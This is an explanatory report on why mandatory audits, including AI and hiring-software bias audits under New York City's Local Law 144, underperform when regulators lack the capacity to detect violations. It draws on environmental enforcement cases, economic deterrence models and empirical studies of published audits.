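# Why mandatory AI audits underperform when regulators cannot detect violations

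## What does a regulator have to detect for an audit requirement to work?

An audit mandate is a legal duty on a company to have its conduct or systems examined against a standard, usually with a written report. In the United States, private examiners check imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment on behalf of federal agencies. The companies being examined generally hire and pay the examiners, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. Lawmakers have since extended audit mandates to artificial intelligence. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and an Illinois law of July 2026 requires outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

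Governments turn to private auditors largely because they have too few inspectors. In 2006, for example, the United States Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million shipments of imported food that reached the country, a little over 1 percent (McAllister 2012, *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*). An audit mandate moves much of the labour and cost of checking onto the companies, but somebody still has to find the companies that ignore it and the audits that are worthless. McAllister, a legal scholar who wants governments to use private auditors more, argues that agencies must then audit the auditors. To do so they need detection capacity, which is the staff, skills, data, access and legal powers that let a regulator find out for itself which companies the law covers, which of them have not complied and which reports are false.

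An audit mandate may underperform because regulators have a weak capacity to detect violations. Other possible explanations are that the standard is too vague for anyone to fail, the legal definitions exempt most companies, the fines are trivial, or the auditors depend too much on their clients. Comparing these explanations requires a fairly exact idea of what there is to detect, which the example of a hypothetical factory can provide.

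Suppose a dye works discharges its wastewater into a river, and its permit allows at most 2 milligrams of zinc per litre. The law requires every dye works that uses more than ten tonnes of dye a year to hire an outside laboratory to measure its discharge once a year, and to send the laboratory's report to the environmental agency.

### Who does the examining

ISO's international standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. At the dye works, the criterion is the 2-milligram limit. Testing by the works' own chemist, who knows the plant well but answers to its owner, is internal review. Testing by the outside laboratory is a third-party audit, and testing by an agency employee is a government inspection.

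ISO counts regulatory authorities among third parties. McAllister uses the term only for a private auditor or consultant paid by the regulated company. Her narrower definition suits audit mandates better, because a laboratory hoping for next year's contract has different incentives from an inspector on a public salary. The agency also keeps the power to punish. ACUS notes that agencies rely on private assessors' findings but generally do not give them regulatory authority.

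Audits also differ in how much they try to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. A laboratory could verify the 1.6 milligrams recorded in the works' logbook without assessing whether the treatment plant would cope with a busy month.

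### From the statute book to a fine

Several things have to happen for the mandate to protect the river, and the first is that the owner realises the law applies to him. He may not. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, studied the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register for which factories must report their own releases of toxic chemicals. Among Minnesota facilities in 1991, those that broke the reporting duty tended to be small and to release little, and ignorance of the duty explained the violations better than evasion did. This evidence is indirect, because the study used characteristics of the firms as a proxy for what their owners knew. But Peach (1991), in *EPA’s Toxic Release Inventory Program*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee from Congress's audit office, reported that some facilities bought chemicals under trade names and wrongly concluded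 that the reporting rules did not cover them. An owner who buys eleven tonnes of dye under six brand names could make the same mistake.

Once he knows, he has to commission and pay for the audit. The laboratory then has to measure properly, and even a correct reading can mislead. *Monitoring and Reporting Requirements in NPDES Permits* (2021), a federal Environmental Protection Agency training course for officials who write water discharge permits, distinguishes a grab sample, collected in 15 minutes or less, from a composite of many small samples taken over a longer period and from continuous monitoring. The figure will come out low, without any dishonesty, if the laboratory fills one bottle on a morning when the dye vats are idle or samples the pipe upstream of where the dirtiest stream joins it.

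Next, the laboratory has to report what it found, and the agency must read the report and occasionally test it. If the instrument reads 3.1, a violation, and the laboratory reports that figure, the agency can catch it just by reading. But if somebody types 1.9 instead, the report looks compliant, and the agency will usually need an independent repeat measurement, known as a backcheck, to expose the false figure.

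Finally, violations have to lead to sanctions. Peach told the senators that by March 1990, EPA's regional offices had identified 403 facilities that had failed to report to the toxics register. The offices had issued 209 civil complaints and resolved 68, about one for every six facilities identified.

An audit requirement works only if six steps succeed: knowing about the law, commissioning the audit, measuring, reporting, testing the report and punishing violations. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 53 percent of the time. In practice the steps affect one another, since an owner who expects nobody to test the report has less reason to hire a careful laboratory. More inspection also does not improve every step equally. An owner who has never heard of the law needs a letter more than an inspection, but the agency has to know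 he exists before it can write to him.

### Missing reports, false reports and dirty water

The agency has three separate detection tasks. It has to find covered works that filed nothing, reports that are false or inadequate, and harmful discharges that an accurate report would have shown. Any one of these problems can occur without the others, though people often call them all "violations". A works that filed nothing may run a clean plant. A laboratory may invent its figures for a client whose water happens to be clean. An honest report of 3.1 milligrams may go unread, so that zinc still enters the river even though no report is missing or false. And if the works discharges some other poison that the permit doesn't mention, an accurate report on zinc will not reveal it. Better policing of the audits would not help in that case, because the fault is in the standard.

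The agency also needs different resources to find missing reports than to find false ones. Finding missing reports requires a list of covered works that does not depend on the works coming forward, perhaps built from records of dye sales. Finding false reports requires chemists and a right of entry. Suppose that, of 100 covered works, twenty file nothing and another twenty file falsely low figures. An agency with good sales records but no laboratory could find the twenty that filed nothing, make them file, and announce full compliance while still holding at least twenty false reports. If it had a good laboratory but no list, it could retest all eighty filers and expose every false figure, but it would miss the twenty works that did not file.

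In the early years of the toxics register, EPA directed its limited inspection effort mainly at missing reports, a choice Peach thought understandable. EPA and the states estimated that at least 10,000 of some 30,000 covered facilities were not reporting. Of the more than 19,000 facilities that did report, EPA's regions had reviewed the quality of the data at 27. The reviews found omitted chemicals and estimates that were too high or too low, but 27 cases are far too few to show how much of the register was wrong. EPA was not especially good at finding non-reporters either. Several regions lacked adequate screening for them, and the law gave the agency no explicit power to inspect, so it had to use its powers under other environmental statutes.

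Better data helps regulators find missing reports less than one might expect, because a facility that appears in one database but not in another is only a lead that someone has to investigate. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) dealt with attempts to find non-filers by comparing regulatory databases. The comparisons flagged many facilities, but in one review of data from 2011 to 2015, only 4 percent of them were actual non-filers, EHS Daily Advisor reported, and EPA staff found the follow-up resource-intensive.

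### Four sources of information

The agency can learn about the dye works from complaints, the works' own reports, third-party audits, or measurements the agency takes itself.

Complaints take the agency little effort to collect, but people report only what they notice. An angler may well report a river that has turned purple, which may be legal, but nobody reports the colourless zinc until fish die. Complainants also have to know that there is a rule and where to look for evidence. Peach described a telephone poll in three counties with high toxic emissions, where between 54 and 60 percent of residents did not know that the public could see the emissions data. Complaint-driven enforcement, in which the regulator acts mainly when someone complains, inherits these gaps. It also needs an office that handles complaints competently. Complaint handling was one of the weaknesses a state audit found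 in New York City's enforcement of its hiring-software law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Self-reporting, where the company supplies the data on which the regulator judges it, gives far more frequent figures than any outsider could. According to the EPA course, a permitting authority with an unlimited budget might take every sample itself or give the whole job to an impartial third party, but because budgets are limited, it generally relies on the permit holder. The course lists what can go wrong, including poor laboratory technique, falsified records and sampling only on the best discharge days. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021), a review by the same congressional audit office under its present name, the Government Accountability Office, explains that EPA's national database automatically flags missing discharge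 reports and reported figures above the permit limit. It would therefore flag the true figure of 3.1, but not the 1.9 typed in its place. The database also has no discharge reports for most permit holders, since only about 60,000 of roughly 335,000 permitted facilities had to monitor their discharges and report the results in fiscal year 2020.

In a third-party audit, an outsider does the measuring, but the company usually picks that outsider. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business can compromise auditors whom technology companies retain. Even an honest auditor sees only some of the evidence. ISO accepts that audit evidence should generally come from samples, because auditors have limited time and resources. Audit rules can also let some errors through. In the European carbon market, as McAllister described it, verifiers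 treated a misstatement as material only if it exceeded 2 or 5 percent, depending on the type of site. Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

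The regulator's own measurements depend least on the company's honesty, but they are scarce. GAO reports that EPA's guidance recommends a comprehensive on-site inspection every two years for major facilities and an inspection every five years for the rest. A dye works that expects the visit can clean up for the day, and if it discharges at night, an inspector may never be there to see it. Government records can also be poor. In EPA's latest assessments of 17 states, only two met its expectations for accurate and complete data in the national database.

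An agency that can take only a few measurements gets more from them if it uses them to test reports. ACUS's suggestions include re-auditing a certain number of private assessments each year and requiring assessors to give the dates of their work so that officials can visit. Take the eighty dye works that filed, twenty of them with false figures. If the agency picks ten at random for an unannounced backcheck, and a backcheck always recognises a false report, the chance of catching at least one is about 95 percent. The agency would quickly learn that it could not trust the reports, but any particular cheat would still have seven chances in eight of escaping that year. Real backchecks are also less conclusive, since a sample taken a month later may differ from an honest report if the discharge has changed.

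The same arithmetic applies to a dispute about AI. Some proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that keeping such bodies honest takes a public agency expert enough to second-guess them, and that a government with such an agency would have much less reason to outsource. This seems about half right. Outsourcing can save a great deal of labour even when the agency checks the results, because ten backchecks take less work than eighty audits. It saves much less in skill, because the agency's chemists must still be good enough for their results on the ten samples to be believed over the laboratory's.

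### Regimes with a track record

Frontier AI audits are too new to have much of a record, but there is a record of oversight for hiring software in New York City, pollution in the United States, India and elsewhere, and banks' risk models. These cases are comparable because in each one the company knows far more than the regulator, which judges it largely on material produced by the company or its paid auditor. Bank rules differ in that they rely mainly on validation inside the bank and on government supervisors, not outside auditors. Banks can therefore provide evidence about supervisors who struggle to test a company's own figures, but very little about how hired auditors behave. In the United States, the general guidance on that validation is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which was issued jointly with two other banking agencies and replaced a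 2011 letter. One of those agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, stated that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, as quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

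## Why would a company or its auditor comply if nobody is likely to check?

Companies follow guidance that carries no penalty, like the banking agencies' advice on risk models, only if they have their own reasons to. An audit mandate adds a threat, and economists usually work out how large it must be using the approach in *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968). Becker assumed that people break a law when they gain more by it than by anything else they could do with their time and money. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

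For a company that only weighs costs, the rule is short. Let c be the cost of complying, F the penalty, and p the chance that the agency catches and punishes a violation. The company complies when

c < p × F.

Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, surveyed the research that grew out of Becker's essay and used this rule as the benchmark. Since the compliance cost c varies from company to company, even a weak threat will lead companies with low costs to comply.

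Suppose an honest audit and the repairs it leads to would cost the dye works $50,000, and the penalty for ignoring the law is $200,000. The works breaks even when p, the chance of being penalized, is 25 percent. Below that, ignoring the law costs less on average than complying.

Becker's p combined the chances of discovery, arrest and conviction, and for an audit mandate it is also a product of several chances. Suppose the agency has a 50 percent chance of noticing that a company filed nothing, a 30 percent chance of then investigating and proving the breach, and a 50 percent chance of then imposing the fine. The company's overall chance of being fined is 7.5 percent. With a $200,000 fine, the expected penalty is $15,000, while complying would cost $50,000. The fine would have to rise to about $667,000 for the expected penalty to equal the cost of complying.

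In this example, weak detection matters more than weak punishment. If the agency noticed and proved every breach but still fined only half the offenders, p would be 50 percent and the works would comply. If it fined every proven offender but detected no more than before, p would be only 15 percent. Different numbers could reverse this. With a maximum fine of $40,000, the works would ignore the law even if the agency caught it every time. Audits would be missing in both cases, so low compliance alone doesn't show that detection is the problem.

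### Why not just raise the fine?

Inspectors cost money, but writing a larger penalty into a statute costs almost nothing. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders care only about the product of p and F, society loses least by letting p fall close to zero and raising F to match. He thought similar reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished them harshly. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe.

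Statutes also often cap fines, and Heyes points out that no fine can take more than a company owns. Some large corporations put their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets, which further reduces what a regulator can collect. Raising F may also be a poor substitute for raising p. Becker cited statistical studies of seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the sentence did, though companies may not respond in the same way.

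Better detection can also backfire if it covers only one kind of violation. Suppose the agency improves its list of dye works, so that a missing report now leads to the $200,000 fine 30 percent of the time. Filing nothing then has an expected cost of $60,000, more than the $50,000 for an honest audit. But if a lenient laboratory will supply a clean report for $5,000, and the agency exposes only 2 percent of such reports, a sham audit has an expected cost of $9,000. The works therefore files a sham audit and keeps discharging zinc, while the agency's compliance figures improve.

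Companies can also spend money to make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes gives the example of a factory that sets up clean but useless areas so that an inspector is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending and more thorough inspections discourage it, so an agency may do better with fewer but more thorough ones.

### The auditor's choice

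The works can buy a sham report only if the laboratory is willing to sell one. The laboratory may lose the client if it honestly reports a violation, and it risks being caught in a false report only if somebody measures again. A laboratory that considers only money therefore reports truthfully when the chance of a recheck, multiplied by its loss if caught, exceeds the value of keeping the client. If being caught would cost it $60,000 and the client is worth $10,000, the chance of a recheck must exceed one in six, assuming a recheck always exposes a false report. If a recheck exposes only half of false reports, the chance must exceed one in three.

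A client is worth the profit the laboratory expects from all of that client's future business, which can be much more than one fee. A client worth $10,000 a year for five years is worth roughly $50,000, and the chance of a recheck must then be above five in six to keep the laboratory honest. But a laboratory that would lose its licence, and $200,000 of work for other clients, has reason to give a $10,000 client truthful results once the chance passes one in twenty.

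An agency that cannot afford many backchecks can still increase what a laboratory loses if caught, or it can choose and pay the laboratory itself, so that the laboratory doesn't lose business by delivering an unwelcome report. For example, an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random backchecks with changes to who hired and paid the auditors. The same calculation applies to effort as well as honesty. A laboratory saves money by skipping half the samples whether or not the client's water is clean, and it risks being caught only if someone rechecks its work.

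### When does it pay to confess?

Many regulators ask companies to report their own violations in exchange for a lower penalty. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a risk-neutral offender confesses only if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty times the chance of being caught anyway. For the dye works, with a full penalty of $200,000 and a 7.5 percent chance of being caught, the highest penalty that would draw a confession is $15,000. If the chance were zero, the company would confess only if the agency waived the penalty entirely, which would deter nobody.

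Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections an agency needs. If an agency inspects a quarter of 100 factories, 40 of which break the rules, it makes 25 visits. If those 40 report themselves, the agency can inspect the other 60 at the same rate with only 15 visits, and the incentive to obey stays the same. Kaplow and Shavell showed that the best scheme of this kind always keeps some chance of inspection. Self-reporting therefore doesn't help an agency that has no capacity to detect violations.

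Confessing can cost a company more than the reduced penalty. In one model that Heyes describes, a company that reports a broken pollution control must also repair it, and may keep quiet to avoid the bill. In that model, a heavier fine for the original breach can make matters worse by discouraging the report that would have led to the repair. This may be one reason why companies tend to confess to small violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) examined the EPA policy that rewards companies for auditing themselves and disclosing what they find, and found that the typical violation disclosed was fairly minor.

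A company also has to know what it did before it can confess. An internal audit produces documents that a regulator or an opponent in court might later obtain, so a manager who suspects a problem has some reason not to investigate.

### What silence gives away

In theory, companies with good results will publish them without any threat, and this will expose the rest. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. The seller knows how many apples each box holds, from zero to 100. He can label a box vaguely, but he cannot lie. If he promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty.

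The same reasoning applies to bias audits of hiring software. Their main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so a ratio near 1 is good. If four employers have ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 and none of them publishes, applicants can only assume the average, about 0.79. The two best employers therefore gain by publishing. That lowers the average of the remaining two to 0.675, so the employer with 0.75 publishes as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the worst employer silent, and applicants can infer that its ratio is low.

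Unravelling requires honest labels and a buyer who can tell when the seller is withholding something. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a seller or regulated firm that may conceal facts from a buyer or regulator but may not misstate them. If the buyer or regulator can tell that facts are being withheld, the right response to silence is what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Grossman's buyers can tell because they know that the seller has counted his apples.

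Outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave one reason managers keep quiet about things such as earnings forecasts, which is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Silence may then be innocent, so managers with bad news can hide it by saying nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple case in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is poor says nothing, and buyers cannot tell him apart from sellers whose tests were inconclusive.

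Audit mandates can create the same confusion. Null compliance means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company that published no audit broke the law or was never covered by it. Suppose the employer with the 0.60 ratio is one of ten that published no audit, and the other nine use no hiring software. An applicant who picks one of the ten at random has a one in ten chance of finding the offender. In New York City, few employers posted audits, and outsiders face this kind of uncertainty about most of the rest.

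Null compliance also lowers p, because complainants and inspectors don't know where to start. If a rule required every employer the law doesn't cover to publish a statement saying so, far fewer employers would be silent for innocent reasons. Somebody would still have to check the statements, but a false one would give an investigator a specific claim to disprove.

### Companies that comply anyway

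In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed to evidence that firms complied with pollution rules most of the time even though enforcement was weak. Economists now call this the Harrington paradox, because the reasoning above predicts widespread violations. Heyes repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where officials issued notices for about 800 pollution violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. Those penalties averaged $221, which comes to less than $6 per violation when spread across all the known violations.

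Harrington's own explanation was targeting. The agency sorts firms into those that passed their last inspection and those that failed. It forgives a violation by a firm in good standing but moves the firm to a watch list, where the next violation brings the maximum fine. A firm on the list returns to good standing by passing an inspection.

Suppose compliance costs $50,000 a year, the maximum fine is $40,000, and inspectors visit every firm every year. A firm that always violates ends up paying $40,000 a year. If it violates while in good standing and complies while on the list, it spends $50,000 every second year, an average of $25,000 a year. It will therefore alternate, complying half the time even though the fine is smaller than the cost of complying and the agency never collects one.

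Shimshack and Ward (2019) report that many US agencies, including the EPA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, routinely treat frequent violators harshly. They add that threats against firms that seldom offend may take few resources to sustain, because the regulator rarely has to carry them out. A low number of fines can therefore be a sign that the threat is working.

It is less certain how well the two-group scheme works in general. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result relies heavily on all firms being identical and the agency knowing their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, and participants' compliance shifted less sharply than the theory predicts.

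*Regulatory Dealing*, a 1999 paper by Heyes and Rickman, models an agency that bargains with a firm across different rules. If obeying each of two rules costs the firm 15 and the fine for breaking either is 10, the firm will break both under strict enforcement and pay 20 in fines. If the agency instead offers to overlook one breach in return for obedience on the other rule, the firm will obey that rule, because it would rather spend 15 than pay 20.

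Both explanations show how an agency can get firms to comply with few or small fines, but both depend on inspections. An agency cannot put a firm on a watch list, or overlook a breach in exchange for something, unless it knows what the firm did. The Harrington paradox therefore gives an agency that rarely inspects much less reason to expect compliance than the Connecticut figures might suggest.

Reputation and liability add to the penalty. Customers, investors or employees may leave a company that breaks the law, and some US environmental statutes let citizens sue it themselves. Heyes described such suits as a major part of enforcement under the Clean Water Act. Reputation and liability can make the total penalty, F, far larger than the official fine, but only if somebody discovers the violation, so F is still multiplied by p, the probability of detection.

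Norms can encourage compliance even when there is no chance of detection. Heyes notes that statistical studies of reporting typically find that some firms would keep reporting without enforcement. He also cites research suggesting that people comply more readily when those around them do, and that coercion can weaken their desire to behave well voluntarily. If compliance spreads this way, it may be hard to get companies to comply later with a mandate that most ignored in its first year.

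Harrington may also have overstated the paradox. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, found that Norwegian firms often committed minor violations, which the authorities treated leniently, and less often committed serious ones, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. Becker's approach would predict this pattern, and Nyborg and Telle regard the paradox as an unproven hypothesis.

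Official compliance rates are weak evidence that firms comply when nobody is likely to check, because agencies generally count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by Congress's audit office that only 3 percent of the pollution sources listed as fully compliant with air limits actually were. Another early American study estimated that 65 percent of industrial sources were in violation, but only 11 percent of the time, so the same factories could look mostly noncompliant or mostly compliant depending on whether one counted violators or time in violation.

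Becker's rule is therefore better at predicting whether compliance will rise or fall than at predicting how many companies will comply. It implies that more checking should help where the penalty exceeds the cost of complying, and that a higher fine should achieve little where nobody checks. Forecasting a compliance rate would also require knowing every company's costs, how many companies are honest regardless, and what their managers believe about p. Those beliefs may have little to do with official announcements. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* reports a small Norwegian field experiment in which telling firms that audits would become more frequent had no effect on compliance, whereas auditing a firm substantially raised its later compliance. The rule also doesn't apply to an owner who has never heard of the law, since he isn't weighing the penalty against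 the cost of complying. The most informative evidence on detection comes from cases where the chance of a check changed while the fines, the standard and the auditors' pay stayed the same, and such cases are rare.

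## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, combined a narrow definition, wide discretion for employers and very little checking from the start, so nobody can isolate the effect of the weak checking. But researchers have counted the audits that employers published, interviewed the people who carried them out and reanalysed the results, and state auditors have tested the city's enforcement.

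Councilwoman Laurie Cumbo proposed the law in early 2020, and the City Council enacted it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, held two rounds of public comment and postponed it twice before it took effect in July 2023.

### The duties and the definition

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under DCWP's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

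Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. Suppose two employers lease the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. One bases its decision half on the score and half on the interview. The other gives the score 30 percent, the interview 40 and experience 30. Neither gives the score more weight than everything else, so the law covers neither. It would cover the first employer if that employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score, a change applicants would not notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an awkward mix of technical and organisational features that leaves employers wide latitude to decide whether the law applies to them.

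An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. DLA Piper adds that the notice must list the qualifications the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. But employers don't have to grant a human review unless another law requires one. The companies that build and sell the software have no duties, partly because most of them are outside the city's jurisdiction.

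Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation, and job seekers cannot sue under it.

### Calculating an impact ratio

Suppose 300 white and 150 Black applicants apply for a job, and the software advances 120 of the white applicants and 45 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent. White applicants are the most-selected group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

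0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

For software that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. An employer with a lower ratio may still be able to justify its methods, but a ratio of 0.75 could attract the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit gives a ratio of 0.4 can post that figure and keep using the software.

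### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what an ordinary job seeker would find. They trained 155 students from a large lecture class at Cornell University to look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did this between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the law took effect.

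They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list that combined companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, the country's leading internship providers, and employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search. Including the pilot employers probably raised the number of reports. But the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

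The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 that posted audits were 5 percent of the full group. If all 18 were covered, they would make up 90 percent of covered employers if there were 20, or 9 percent if there were 200. Some of the 18 may fall outside the law, since one posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not a covered tool.

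Wright and colleagues coined the term null compliance for this problem, and they list seven reasons why a student might have found nothing. Some are innocent, such as having no hiring software. An employer may also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software falls outside the definition. Others are probably violations, such as when an employer has never heard of the law, uses its software while still looking for an auditor, or has decided not to post its audit. Some reports may also have been too hard to find.

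The researchers also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 wrote that the law didn't apply to them. Two of the remaining three supplied audits that the students had missed. One company had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which the law's supporters could count as an effect even though it produced no audit. These replies show how employers read the definition, but the sample is small, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer.

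### Why a lawyer might advise silence

At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation that lasts a year is at most $547,500. That maximum exceeds the $365,000 a company paid in 2023 in the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, although Wright and colleagues note that federal or private lawsuits can cost much more than the city's fine.

But if the chance of the city imposing the fine were one in a hundred, failing to post an audit for a year would have an expected cost of $5,475. Posting an impact ratio of 0.7 would certainly give the EEOC and applicants' lawyers a number they would otherwise struggle to get. No federal body had promised employers any protection for results they published under a local law. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that an employer would risk less by breaking the city's law than by following it.

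Some evidence suggests that employers reasoned this way. The published reports in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted a report with low ratios in two categories and later took it down, though it may have stopped using the software. This is what one would expect to see if employers systematically hid bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did.

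A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to notify applicants and employees about such tools but doesn't require bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test that doesn't depend on inspectors, though they will presumably be more willing to show a court favorable results than unfavorable ones.

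### What the auditors encountered

Even an employer that wanted a sound audit could have trouble getting one. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the companion study, is based on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024.

Getting the data was a common problem. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software vendor often has the data and may not want to release it. Some interviewees found that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers blocked access, and one had to be quite aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Some employers also supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the early results indicated a problem.

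Many applicants don't state their race or sex. DCWP's rules forbid auditors from guessing the missing data, but interviewees reported that auditors often inferred it from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. An employer that applied this assumption both to its applicants and to the people it selected would get an impact ratio of 1, however biased its software was.

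The rules also gave almost no guidance on which records to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave excellent results. A regulator who saw only the finished table could not detect this, because the arithmetic would be correct.

The auditors also disagreed about what an auditor was. The law requires them to be independent of the employer and the product but doesn't license or accredit anyone. Some firms both audited clients' systems and advised on fixing them, while others thought that giving advice disqualified them as auditors. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, on the theory that this was independent enough. By comparison, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

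Most interviewees liked the purpose of the law but thought the definition left huge loopholes. Those who knew how the city had drafted it blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 comments the public submitted on the final round of rules in January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and DCWP kept it.

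These witnesses are not neutral. Auditors would get more business from a broader law, and some of the study's authors had submitted comments during the rule-making. But auditors have no obvious reason to invent stories about guessed demographics or in-house audits, since such accounts reflect badly on their trade. A few also saw benefits. One found that the audits led clients to document their AI systems and discuss their use more widely among staff.

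### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

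A typical report includes a table showing each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. The table below lists some of the gaps Gerchick and colleagues found and whether the law permits them.

| Gap or oddity | How common | Does the law permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits | Yes, but the report must give the number |
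| No date of first use for the tool | 86% of audits | No |
| No job or position named | 62% of audits | Yes |
| An impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | Not on a plain reading of the formula |
| Test data in place of real applicants | 16% of reports | Yes, if there is too little real data |
| No 2024 report to follow one from 2023 | 12 of 25 reports | Only if the employer stopped using the tool or the next audit was not yet due |

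Counting the missing applicants could make the impact ratio much lower or higher than the published one. In the earlier example, the published ratio for Black applicants was 0.75. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their race, and all 50 were Black. If the software rejected all of them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 200, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.56. If it advanced all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.19.

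Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share that could have been below 0.8 was 28 percent.

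Some of the test data was nearly useless for detecting bias. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, and random scores will show little bias whatever the real software does.

Audits based on real applicants had a different weakness. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains very little of its own data, or possibly none. Gerchick and colleagues found unexplained identical results in reports posted by different employers. All of these reports came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling is legal and may well explain the duplicates, but such a report cannot show how a particular employer's hiring works.

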